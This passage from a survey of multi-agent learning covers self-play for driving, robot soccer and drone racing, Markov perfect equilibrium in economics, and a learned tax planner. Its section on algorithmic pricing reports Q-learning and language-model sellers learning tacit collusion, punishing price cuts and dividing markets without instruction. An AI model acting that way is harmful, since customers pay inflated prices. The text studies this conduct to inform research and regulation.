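| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with penalty | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
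| Self-play with penalty | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

Half an hour of data cut at-fault collisions to a third of the level with self-play alone and to less than half the level with imitation, but the cars left the road about twice as often as with self-play alone. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a similar idea but takes a large imitation model as its reference.

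Self-play is also used to train driving policies for real vehicles. *DriveZero* (2026), a report by the carmaker Xiaomi, describes a policy trained by reinforcement learning in traffic scenes built from real recordings. By default, only one car in each scene learns, and simple rules or recordings control the rest. For real vehicles, Xiaomi uses a version in which the policy also controls some of the surrounding cars during training. This made little difference on the nuPlan benchmark. Xiaomi explains that the other cars in nuPlan follow a simple rule for keeping their distance, so the benchmark doesn't reward skill in more natural interactions. This is plausible, but the result also means that the policy didn't need multi-agent training to score higher on nuPlan than the recorded human drivers.

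*Pictura* (2026) points out that most self-play simulators give agents exact positions and speeds, which on-board sensors can't supply. *Pictura* and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) therefore give agents simplified camera-like views that render fast enough for large-scale training. Xiaomi trains one policy, then trains a second that sees only camera images to imitate it.

### Soccer, drones and other contests

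Contests between robots are closer to the zero-sum games for which self-play has the best theoretical support. Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained humanoid robots 51 centimetres tall to play one-against-one soccer. They first trained separate policies for getting up and for scoring, then combined these into one policy and trained it against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself.

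The team transferred the policy to real robots without further training. In a test where the robot had to get up and score within ten seconds, it succeeded in 29 of 50 attempts, compared with 35 of 50 in simulation. It also walked almost three times as fast as the robot's standard program. When a stationary opponent had the ball, the robot first moved between the ball and its own goal in all ten trials. Haarnoja and colleagues model the task as a single-agent problem with a hidden state and treat the opponent as part of the environment. The multi-agent element is the use of self-play to supply opponents, and they report that self-play sometimes made learning unstable.

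Su, Gao and colleagues (2025) extended this to teams in *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams*, with two four-legged attackers against one defender. Each robot has fixed skills for walking, dribbling and kicking, and a learned policy selects a skill and a direction five times a second. The attackers and the defender take turns learning. The side that is learning plays against a fixed collection of the other side's earlier policies until it does well enough, and then the sides switch. This is a form of fictitious play, with neural networks in place of best responses.

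The attackers learned when to pass and when to run alone, although the reward had no term for passing. The finished robots played indoors and outdoors using only their onboard sensors and computers. They also played against people. In simulation, the two-level design won 98.3% of 1,000 games against a stationary opponent, while a single network that controlled the joints directly won 37.5%. This result supports dividing the task into skills but provides little evidence about the value of the game model.

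*KlaskTron* (2026), which studied a robotic tabletop game, found that training only against the best past opponent was unstable because it offered too little variety. Choosing past opponents at random worked about as well as favouring recent ones, with each version weighted 10% less than the one after it.

Some of the most successful soccer robots rely on other methods. The team that won the adult-size humanoid competition at RoboCup 2024 used a hierarchical system based on explicit models (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *A Hierarchical, Model-Based System for High-Performance Humanoid Soccer*). The B-Human team won several competitions in 2026, and *B-Human '26* (Hasselbring, Laue and colleagues, 2026) attributes the team's tactical flexibility to a behaviour architecture that draws on leagues with long experience of eleven-a-side play. In *HITTER* (2025), two humanoid robots kept up a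 table tennis rally without joint training, using identical copies of one policy, and the paper leaves Markov games to future work.

Drone racing offers a more direct test of what competition adds. Researchers usually train a racing drone alone and reward it for getting closer to the next gate. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) instead trained two drones against each other. Each drone earned 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it while behind and 50 for finishing a lap first, and lost points for crashes and for turning commands.

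In simulated races without obstacles, the drone trained by competition beat the conventionally trained drone in all 50 races on one track and in 42 of 50 on another. With obstacles, the conventionally trained drone never finished, because its reward discouraged it from turning away from a gate to avoid an obstacle. To separate the effect of the opponent from that of the reward, the team also trained a drone alone with the new reward. It completed 98% of its runs on the easier obstacle track but none on the harder one, so the opponent also mattered. A drone trained with an opponent but rewarded for progress and overtaking, a design borrowed from the racing video game *Gran Turismo*, also failed with obstacles.

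Pasumarti and colleagues then flew the policies on real drones. The average speed of the drone trained by competition differed from its simulated speed by 0.43 metres per second, compared with 0.76 for the drone trained in the usual way. On the harder track without obstacles, the competition-trained drone won two of three real races between them, and the third ended in a collision. Three races are very few, and a drone no better than its opponent would have a 50% chance of winning at least two if none were drawn.

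The drone had learned to take its opponent into account. Its top speed fell from 9.9 to 8.7 metres per second when the opponent had crashed, since it no longer needed to take risks to win. But this sensitivity was also a weakness. One opponent transferred poorly to the real world and consistently lost, but its erratic flying led the better drone to crash in all three of their races, twice when it had a clear lead. A policy at the equilibrium of a zero-sum race would not have this weakness, so the game provided a way to train the drone, but the resulting policy was not an equilibrium.

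### Fleets and shared workspaces

A fleet of warehouse robots usually belongs to one company, which can compute the routes centrally and assign them to the robots. A game model then adds little, as Shoham and colleagues argued for cooperative agents in general.

A dispatcher doesn't need a game to route a large fleet, even when computing all the routes jointly would be too slow. It can put the robots in order and plan each route around the earlier ones, so a hundred robots require a hundred single-robot plans. The routes may not be the best possible, and robots late in the order may face long detours. A single controller can use the same method for two arms that share a workspace, reserving the space above a bin for one arm at a time.

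A game model becomes useful when a single controller can't reach all the robots or its operator doesn't own them all. Suppose robots from two companies share a lift that serves the more urgent job first. Each company then gains by reporting every job as urgent. A planner that treats the reports as accurate leaves out this incentive, while a game model includes it.

Robots that compete as a team also have to anticipate an opponent that no central planner controls. Su and colleagues' soccer players are one example. In *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained robot cars for both a competitive game and a cooperative task. Starting training episodes from unusual states improved the cars' real-world performance by 20%. This result supports the training method but doesn't show how it compares with a central planner.

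### When the other agents are people

Part of the gap between simulation and reality is physical. Beerwerth, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran one multi-agent driving policy in simulation, in a detailed digital copy of their testbed and on the real testbed (*Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab*). They traced the loss of performance to differences between the control software in simulation and on the vehicles, and to the growing realism of the environment. Designers can prepare for physical differences by varying the simulator. For example, Sisask and colleagues randomly changed the strength of each car's steering and acceleration by up to 10%, without giving the policy the changed values. Policies trained without this variation made no meaningful progress when moved to a different simulator.

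Human behaviour is harder to randomise. Gigaflow's varied reward weights produce cautious and reckless drivers, but they all learn in the same population, so they can share a convention that no human follows. *SHRED* (2026) makes the population more realistic by giving cars, cyclists and pedestrians different rewards and ways of moving, but its agents also learn their conventions from one another.

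Tests with simulated people are also limited, because simulated people don't react as real ones would. In the replays that Cornelisse and colleagues used, a recorded driver can't brake or make room for the car under test. Such replays can penalise a car for reasonably relying on others to react, and they hide the harm done by a car that forces others to brake hard. Simulated drivers that follow a distance-keeping rule do react, but much more simply than people. An at-fault collision rate of 0.7% in such a test is useful for comparing policies, but it doesn't predict the rate on a real street.

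People also adapt to machines. If pedestrians learn that a certain car always stops, they may step out in front of it more often, and a policy trained on older recordings would then be applied to a different game. A designer could detect this change only by observing the same streets for long enough after the cars arrive.

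## Uses in economics

Economists mostly use Markov games to describe firms and people whose behaviour they can't design. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* contrasts this "inference culture", in which researchers try to estimate preferences and costs from data, with the "control culture" of engineers, who usually take the rewards and the environment as given and look for a good policy. For example, an economist might model airlines as a Markov game to estimate the cost of opening a route and predict how a merger would change fares.

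### Why economists use Markov perfect equilibrium

Firms in a long-running market can react to anything in the past, so there are usually a great many equilibria. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium I. Observable Actions*, make the case for Markov perfect equilibrium, in which only *payoff-relevant* history matters. They group possible histories so that, if the other players treat all histories in a group alike, each player has the same preferences over its own future strategies after every history in that group. The payoff-relevant state is the coarsest such grouping. For two bakeries, the number of ovens each one owns is payoff-relevant, but last month's prices aren't unless they still affect costs or demand.

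Restricting players to Markov strategies often removes many equilibria, which sharpens predictions, and leaves fewer parameters to estimate. Maskin and Tirole also argue that Markov strategies are the simplest behaviour consistent with rationality, since no player reacts to an event irrelevant to payoffs only because the others do.

They consider the objection that almost any past event might have some tiny effect on future payoffs. All history would then be payoff-relevant, and the restriction would exclude nothing. They answer that if the payoffs of a typical game change slightly, the new game has an equilibrium close to the original one, and such events have little influence in this new equilibrium.

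Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021) point out in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* that the restriction rules out the strategies economists typically use to explain tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without an agreement.

### Firms that invest, enter and leave

Most empirical work of this kind builds on the model that Ericson and Pakes (1995) introduced in *Markov-Perfect Industry Dynamics*. In each period, firm i earns

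πᵢ = rᵢ(x) − cᵢ(aᵢ, x),

where the state x might list the quality of every firm's product, rᵢ is the profit from sales and cᵢ is the cost of investment aᵢ. Investment changes the odds of the next state. Prices affect only current profit, so the economist can solve a one-shot pricing game for each state and use the result as rᵢ. Firms can also leave the market, and outsiders can pay to enter.

With finitely many states and actions, Fink's theorem guarantees an equilibrium, but firms may have to randomise their decisions to enter or leave the market. Most empirical models avoid this by giving each firm a private shock to its profit in every period. Each firm then makes a definite choice based on its shock, while its rivals, who can't see the shock, know only the probability of each choice.

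These models quickly become too large to solve exactly. A market of ten firms, each with 20 possible quality levels, has over ten trillion joint states. One approximation is *oblivious equilibrium*, which Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy proposed in 2008. Each firm tracks only its own state and assumes the rest of the market stays at its long-run average. As with a mean-field game, the approximation works best with many firms of similar size and no shocks that affect them all.

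Another option is to replace the table of values with a neural network. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains that the number of points on a grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables, whereas the computing resources a network needs depend on its number of parameters. *Algorithmic Predation* (2025) describes work that uses self-play to find candidate equilibria in pricing games with a fixed last period and continuous actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning For Nash Equilibria in Non-Renewable Resource Differential Games* tests a learning method on markets for exhaustible resources and finds that the older iterative methods are accurate when there are few state variables. The *Survey* reports that exact methods generally match or beat reinforcement learning in its simulations wherever they are feasible. It also warns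 that a learning algorithm can settle on a poor policy without any sign of a problem.

### Estimation with several equilibria

To estimate an entry cost, an economist can guess it, solve the game, compare the predicted behaviour with the data and improve the guess. This means solving the game again for every guess, and a guess with several equilibria gives several predictions. Two-step methods avoid both problems if all the data come from one equilibrium:

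1. Estimate from the data how often firms make each choice in each state.
2. Treat these frequencies as the rivals' policies, which turns each firm's problem into an ordinary MDP. Then find the costs that make the observed choices best responses.

Suppose outsiders enter an empty market in 73% of periods. Under the usual assumption about the private shocks, the value of entering minus the value of staying out is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1, in units of the shocks' size. The first step also shows what tends to happen after entry, so only the profits and costs remain unknown.

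The first step is imprecise for states that rarely occur, and hidden differences between markets can also distort its results. For example, a booming town attracts many firms and keeps them all profitable, which makes rivals look harmless. Aguirregabiria and colleagues cite two applications in which competition seemed to have almost no effect on firms, or even to help them, until the model allowed for such differences.

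Blevins and Jeong (2026), in *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Equilibria in Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games*, measured how often a model of two competing firms has more than one equilibrium. The firms enter and leave a market at random moments, never simultaneously. The search covered over 100 million combinations of parameters, and most had only one equilibrium. But up to 16% had more than one when the market couldn't profitably support both firms, discount rates were standard and chances to move were not too rare.

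These cases resemble the doorway game. They typically have two stable equilibria, each favouring a different firm, and an unstable symmetric one. In the median case, the long-run share of time with both firms in the market differs by 12.8 percentage points across the three equilibria. In simulations, an estimator that assumed a single equilibrium sometimes converged to the unstable one, even though a stable one had generated the data. A two-step estimator found the correct equilibrium.

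Whatever the estimator, data can show which equilibrium firms are playing now, but not which one they would play after a new subsidy. Blevins and Jeong found that the choice of equilibrium can strongly affect predictions about which firm benefits. They also give a condition that guarantees a single equilibrium when firms are symmetric and recover their whole entry cost on leaving, so an economist can sometimes rule out multiple equilibria in advance.

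### How remembered prices allow punishment

In the Ericson–Pakes model, firms set prices without regard to past prices. Pricing software can store past prices as part of the state, which lets a Markov policy respond to them.

Suppose two sellers each choose a high or a low price in every period. They earn 10 each if both prices are high and 6 each if both are low. If only one seller charges the low price, that seller earns 12 and the other earns 2. A seller always earns more in the current period by charging the low price, so if the game has a single state, the only stationary equilibrium is for both to charge it in every period.

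Suppose the state records the last pair of prices, and both sellers follow the rule "charge the high price if our last prices were equal, and the low price otherwise". A seller that undercuts gains 2 immediately. In the next period, both charge the low price, which costs the undercutter 4, before both return to the high price. With γ = 0.9, this punishment costs 3.6 in present value, so undercutting is unprofitable. Refusing to take part in the punishment is also unprofitable, because that seller would prolong it and earn 2 instead of 6. The rule is therefore a Markov perfect equilibrium of the game with this larger state.

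Past prices are not part of the state in Maskin and Tirole's sense, because they affect neither costs nor demand here. A seller reacts to them only because its rival does. Programming a seller to remember past prices therefore makes tacit collusion possible, whether or not the programmer intends it.

### Q-learning sellers

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs find such strategies by themselves. In their main experiment, two sellers with a unit cost of 1 offered similar products. If they played only once, the equilibrium price would be about 1.47, while a monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.92. Each seller chose among 15 prices spanning slightly more than this range.

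The state was the last pair of prices, so there were 225 states. Each seller ran its own Q-learning program with γ = 0.95 and treated its rival as part of the environment. The sellers began by choosing prices at random and experimented less over time. A session ended when neither seller's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods. The team ran 1,000 sessions for each setting.

Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by the profit gain,

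Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 at the one-shot equilibrium and 1 at the monopoly price. Across 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation, the average gain ranged from 70% to 90%.

They then forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. If both had been charging 1.78, the other seller cut its own price by about 13% in the next period, to roughly 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first seller's discounted profit by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

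In about half the sessions of the main experiment, both sellers were playing best responses along the path that play followed. The average loss from imperfect responses was only 0.2%. A Markov perfect equilibrium requires best responses from every state, and very few pairs met that condition, which is unsurprising for programs that learn by trial and error.

| Version of the experiment | Average profit gain |
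|---|---|
| Two sellers, main experiment | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| Large random changes in demand | 70% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | Below 60% |
| Discount factor of 0.35 | 16% |

### Slow learning and false collusion

One objection is that the sellers learn too slowly to matter. With moderate settings, a session took 850,000 periods on average, which is about eight years if prices change every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that prices begin to rise much earlier and that firms could train their software in simulation first.

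The benefit of advance training mostly disappeared when trained sellers were paired with new partners. Their profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, much as the Hanabi agents failed with partners from other training runs. The new pairs then learned to keep prices high in less than a tenth of the time the original training took.

Faster algorithms weaken the objection further. Hettich (2021) found that sellers using deep Q-networks, which replace the table with a neural network, colluded significantly faster. Collusion disappeared in larger markets with up to ten sellers, but it was more effective when the programs' state described how their rivals learn. Friedrich and co-authors (2025) found that deep-learning sellers can also learn to collude when they have a fixed stock to sell by a deadline, as with airline tickets.

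The high prices may also come from a failure to learn. Suppose one of the High–Low sellers ignores the future and last tried the low price when its rival was charging it too. It therefore expects the low price to earn 6 and the high price to earn 10. If it then stops experimenting, it will never discover that undercutting would now earn 12. In 2008, Waltman and Kaymak found that short-sighted sellers without memory restricted their output even more than sellers that could punish each other, so punishment can't explain their result.

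Calvano and colleagues tested sellers without memory and found that they made only modest gains, which suggests that punishment matters in the main experiment. Even so, *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that Q-learning sellers can settle permanently on high prices without punishment, and gives a lower limit on the probability that this happens. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) reports a theoretical limit on how much sellers can experiment if collusion is to be possible.

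Customers pay too much in either case, but the remedies differ. If the sellers have failed to learn, a competitor with better software can profit by undercutting them, but it can't if the sellers punish price cuts. A regulator that looks only for punishment will miss high prices that result from failed learning.

### Language-model sellers and real markets

A language model can set prices without a long trial period. Fish and co-authors (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that language-model sellers quickly reached prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions substantially affected how high prices went. Language-model sellers can also divide up markets. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which firms that sold several goods and remembered past rounds came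 to specialise in different goods without communicating.

Most of these experiments use identical or very similar sellers, which probably makes collusion easier. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that when sellers differ in patience, the less patient one has a stronger reason to undercut. In the High–Low example, a seller with γ = 0.4 gains 2 by undercutting and loses only 1.6 from the punishment, so the high price can't last under that rule, however patient the other seller is.

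The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Learning to Charge More* cites a 2024 study in which stations that adopted the software raised their margins only if they had local competitors. If the software had only predicted demand better, isolated stations should have gained too. But the researchers had to infer which stations used the software from sudden changes in their pricing, and higher margins don't show whether the programs punish price cuts.

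Most court cases in the United States have concerned sellers who agreed on prices or shared a pricing program, rather than programs that learned separately, as those of Calvano and colleagues did. In one case, poster sellers on Amazon agreed on prices and then programmed their software to apply the agreement. The American Antitrust Institute (2025) says that the most litigated arrangement is one in which competitors share a program that collects information from all of them and sets the pricing rules. Such a program resembles a central planner for the sellers. High prices that separate programs reach without communicating are generally lawful in the United States. Calvano and colleagues suggest that regulators could obtain such programs and test them in a simulated market, which they can't do with human managers.

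### A planner that learns tax rules

Economists also use learning agents to design policies. In *The AI Economist* (2021; journal version 2022), Zheng, Trott and colleagues trained a planner together with simulated workers. The planner sets income tax rates for different brackets and shares out the revenue, and the workers respond to the taxes. The workers differ in skill, and they gather materials, trade and build houses.

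For any fixed tax policy, the workers play a Markov game, and the planner acts like the leader in a Stackelberg game. Training can be unstable because the workers and the planner learn at the same time, so the team introduced difficulties gradually and rewarded some randomness in behaviour.

In simple one-step economies, the planner found the tax policy that is optimal in economic theory. In the richer simulation, an earlier version, *The AI Economist* (2020), reports a 16% improvement in the trade-off between equality and productivity over the best of several standard tax systems, including one based on a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The learned taxes performed well even though some workers gamed them, for example by alternating between high and low incomes. In an online experiment with human participants, however, a learned tax policy did only about as well as the Saez formula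 on the same trade-off, but better on a measure that gives more weight to people with low incomes.

A follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), applies the approach to a simulation of the COVID-19 pandemic and uses simpler policies that people can inspect. The paper describes the work as a proof of concept and does not endorse using the policies in practice. *Optimal Trade and Industrial Policies in the Global Economy* (2024) uses deep-learning tools to compute trade policies for several governments at once. The governments take turns, in random order, choosing a best response to the others' policies. *Institutional AI* proposes market rules in the form of public "governance graphs" to control collusion between language-model sellers.

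The main weakness of learned policies is that they depend on how the simulated people behave. Suppose a person's taxable income is proportional to (1 − τ)^e, where τ is the tax rate and e measures how strongly people respond to taxes. The rate that raises the most revenue is 1/(1 + e). If the simulated workers have e = 0.25, a planner that maximises revenue will learn a rate of 80%. If real people have e = 1, the best rate is 50%, and a rate of 80% raises 36% less revenue. More training in the same simulation would not correct this error.

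The methods economists use to estimate firms' costs could help here, since they can also estimate how people respond to incentives. But these estimates are most reliable for policies similar to those already tried, and a learning planner may choose a very different one.
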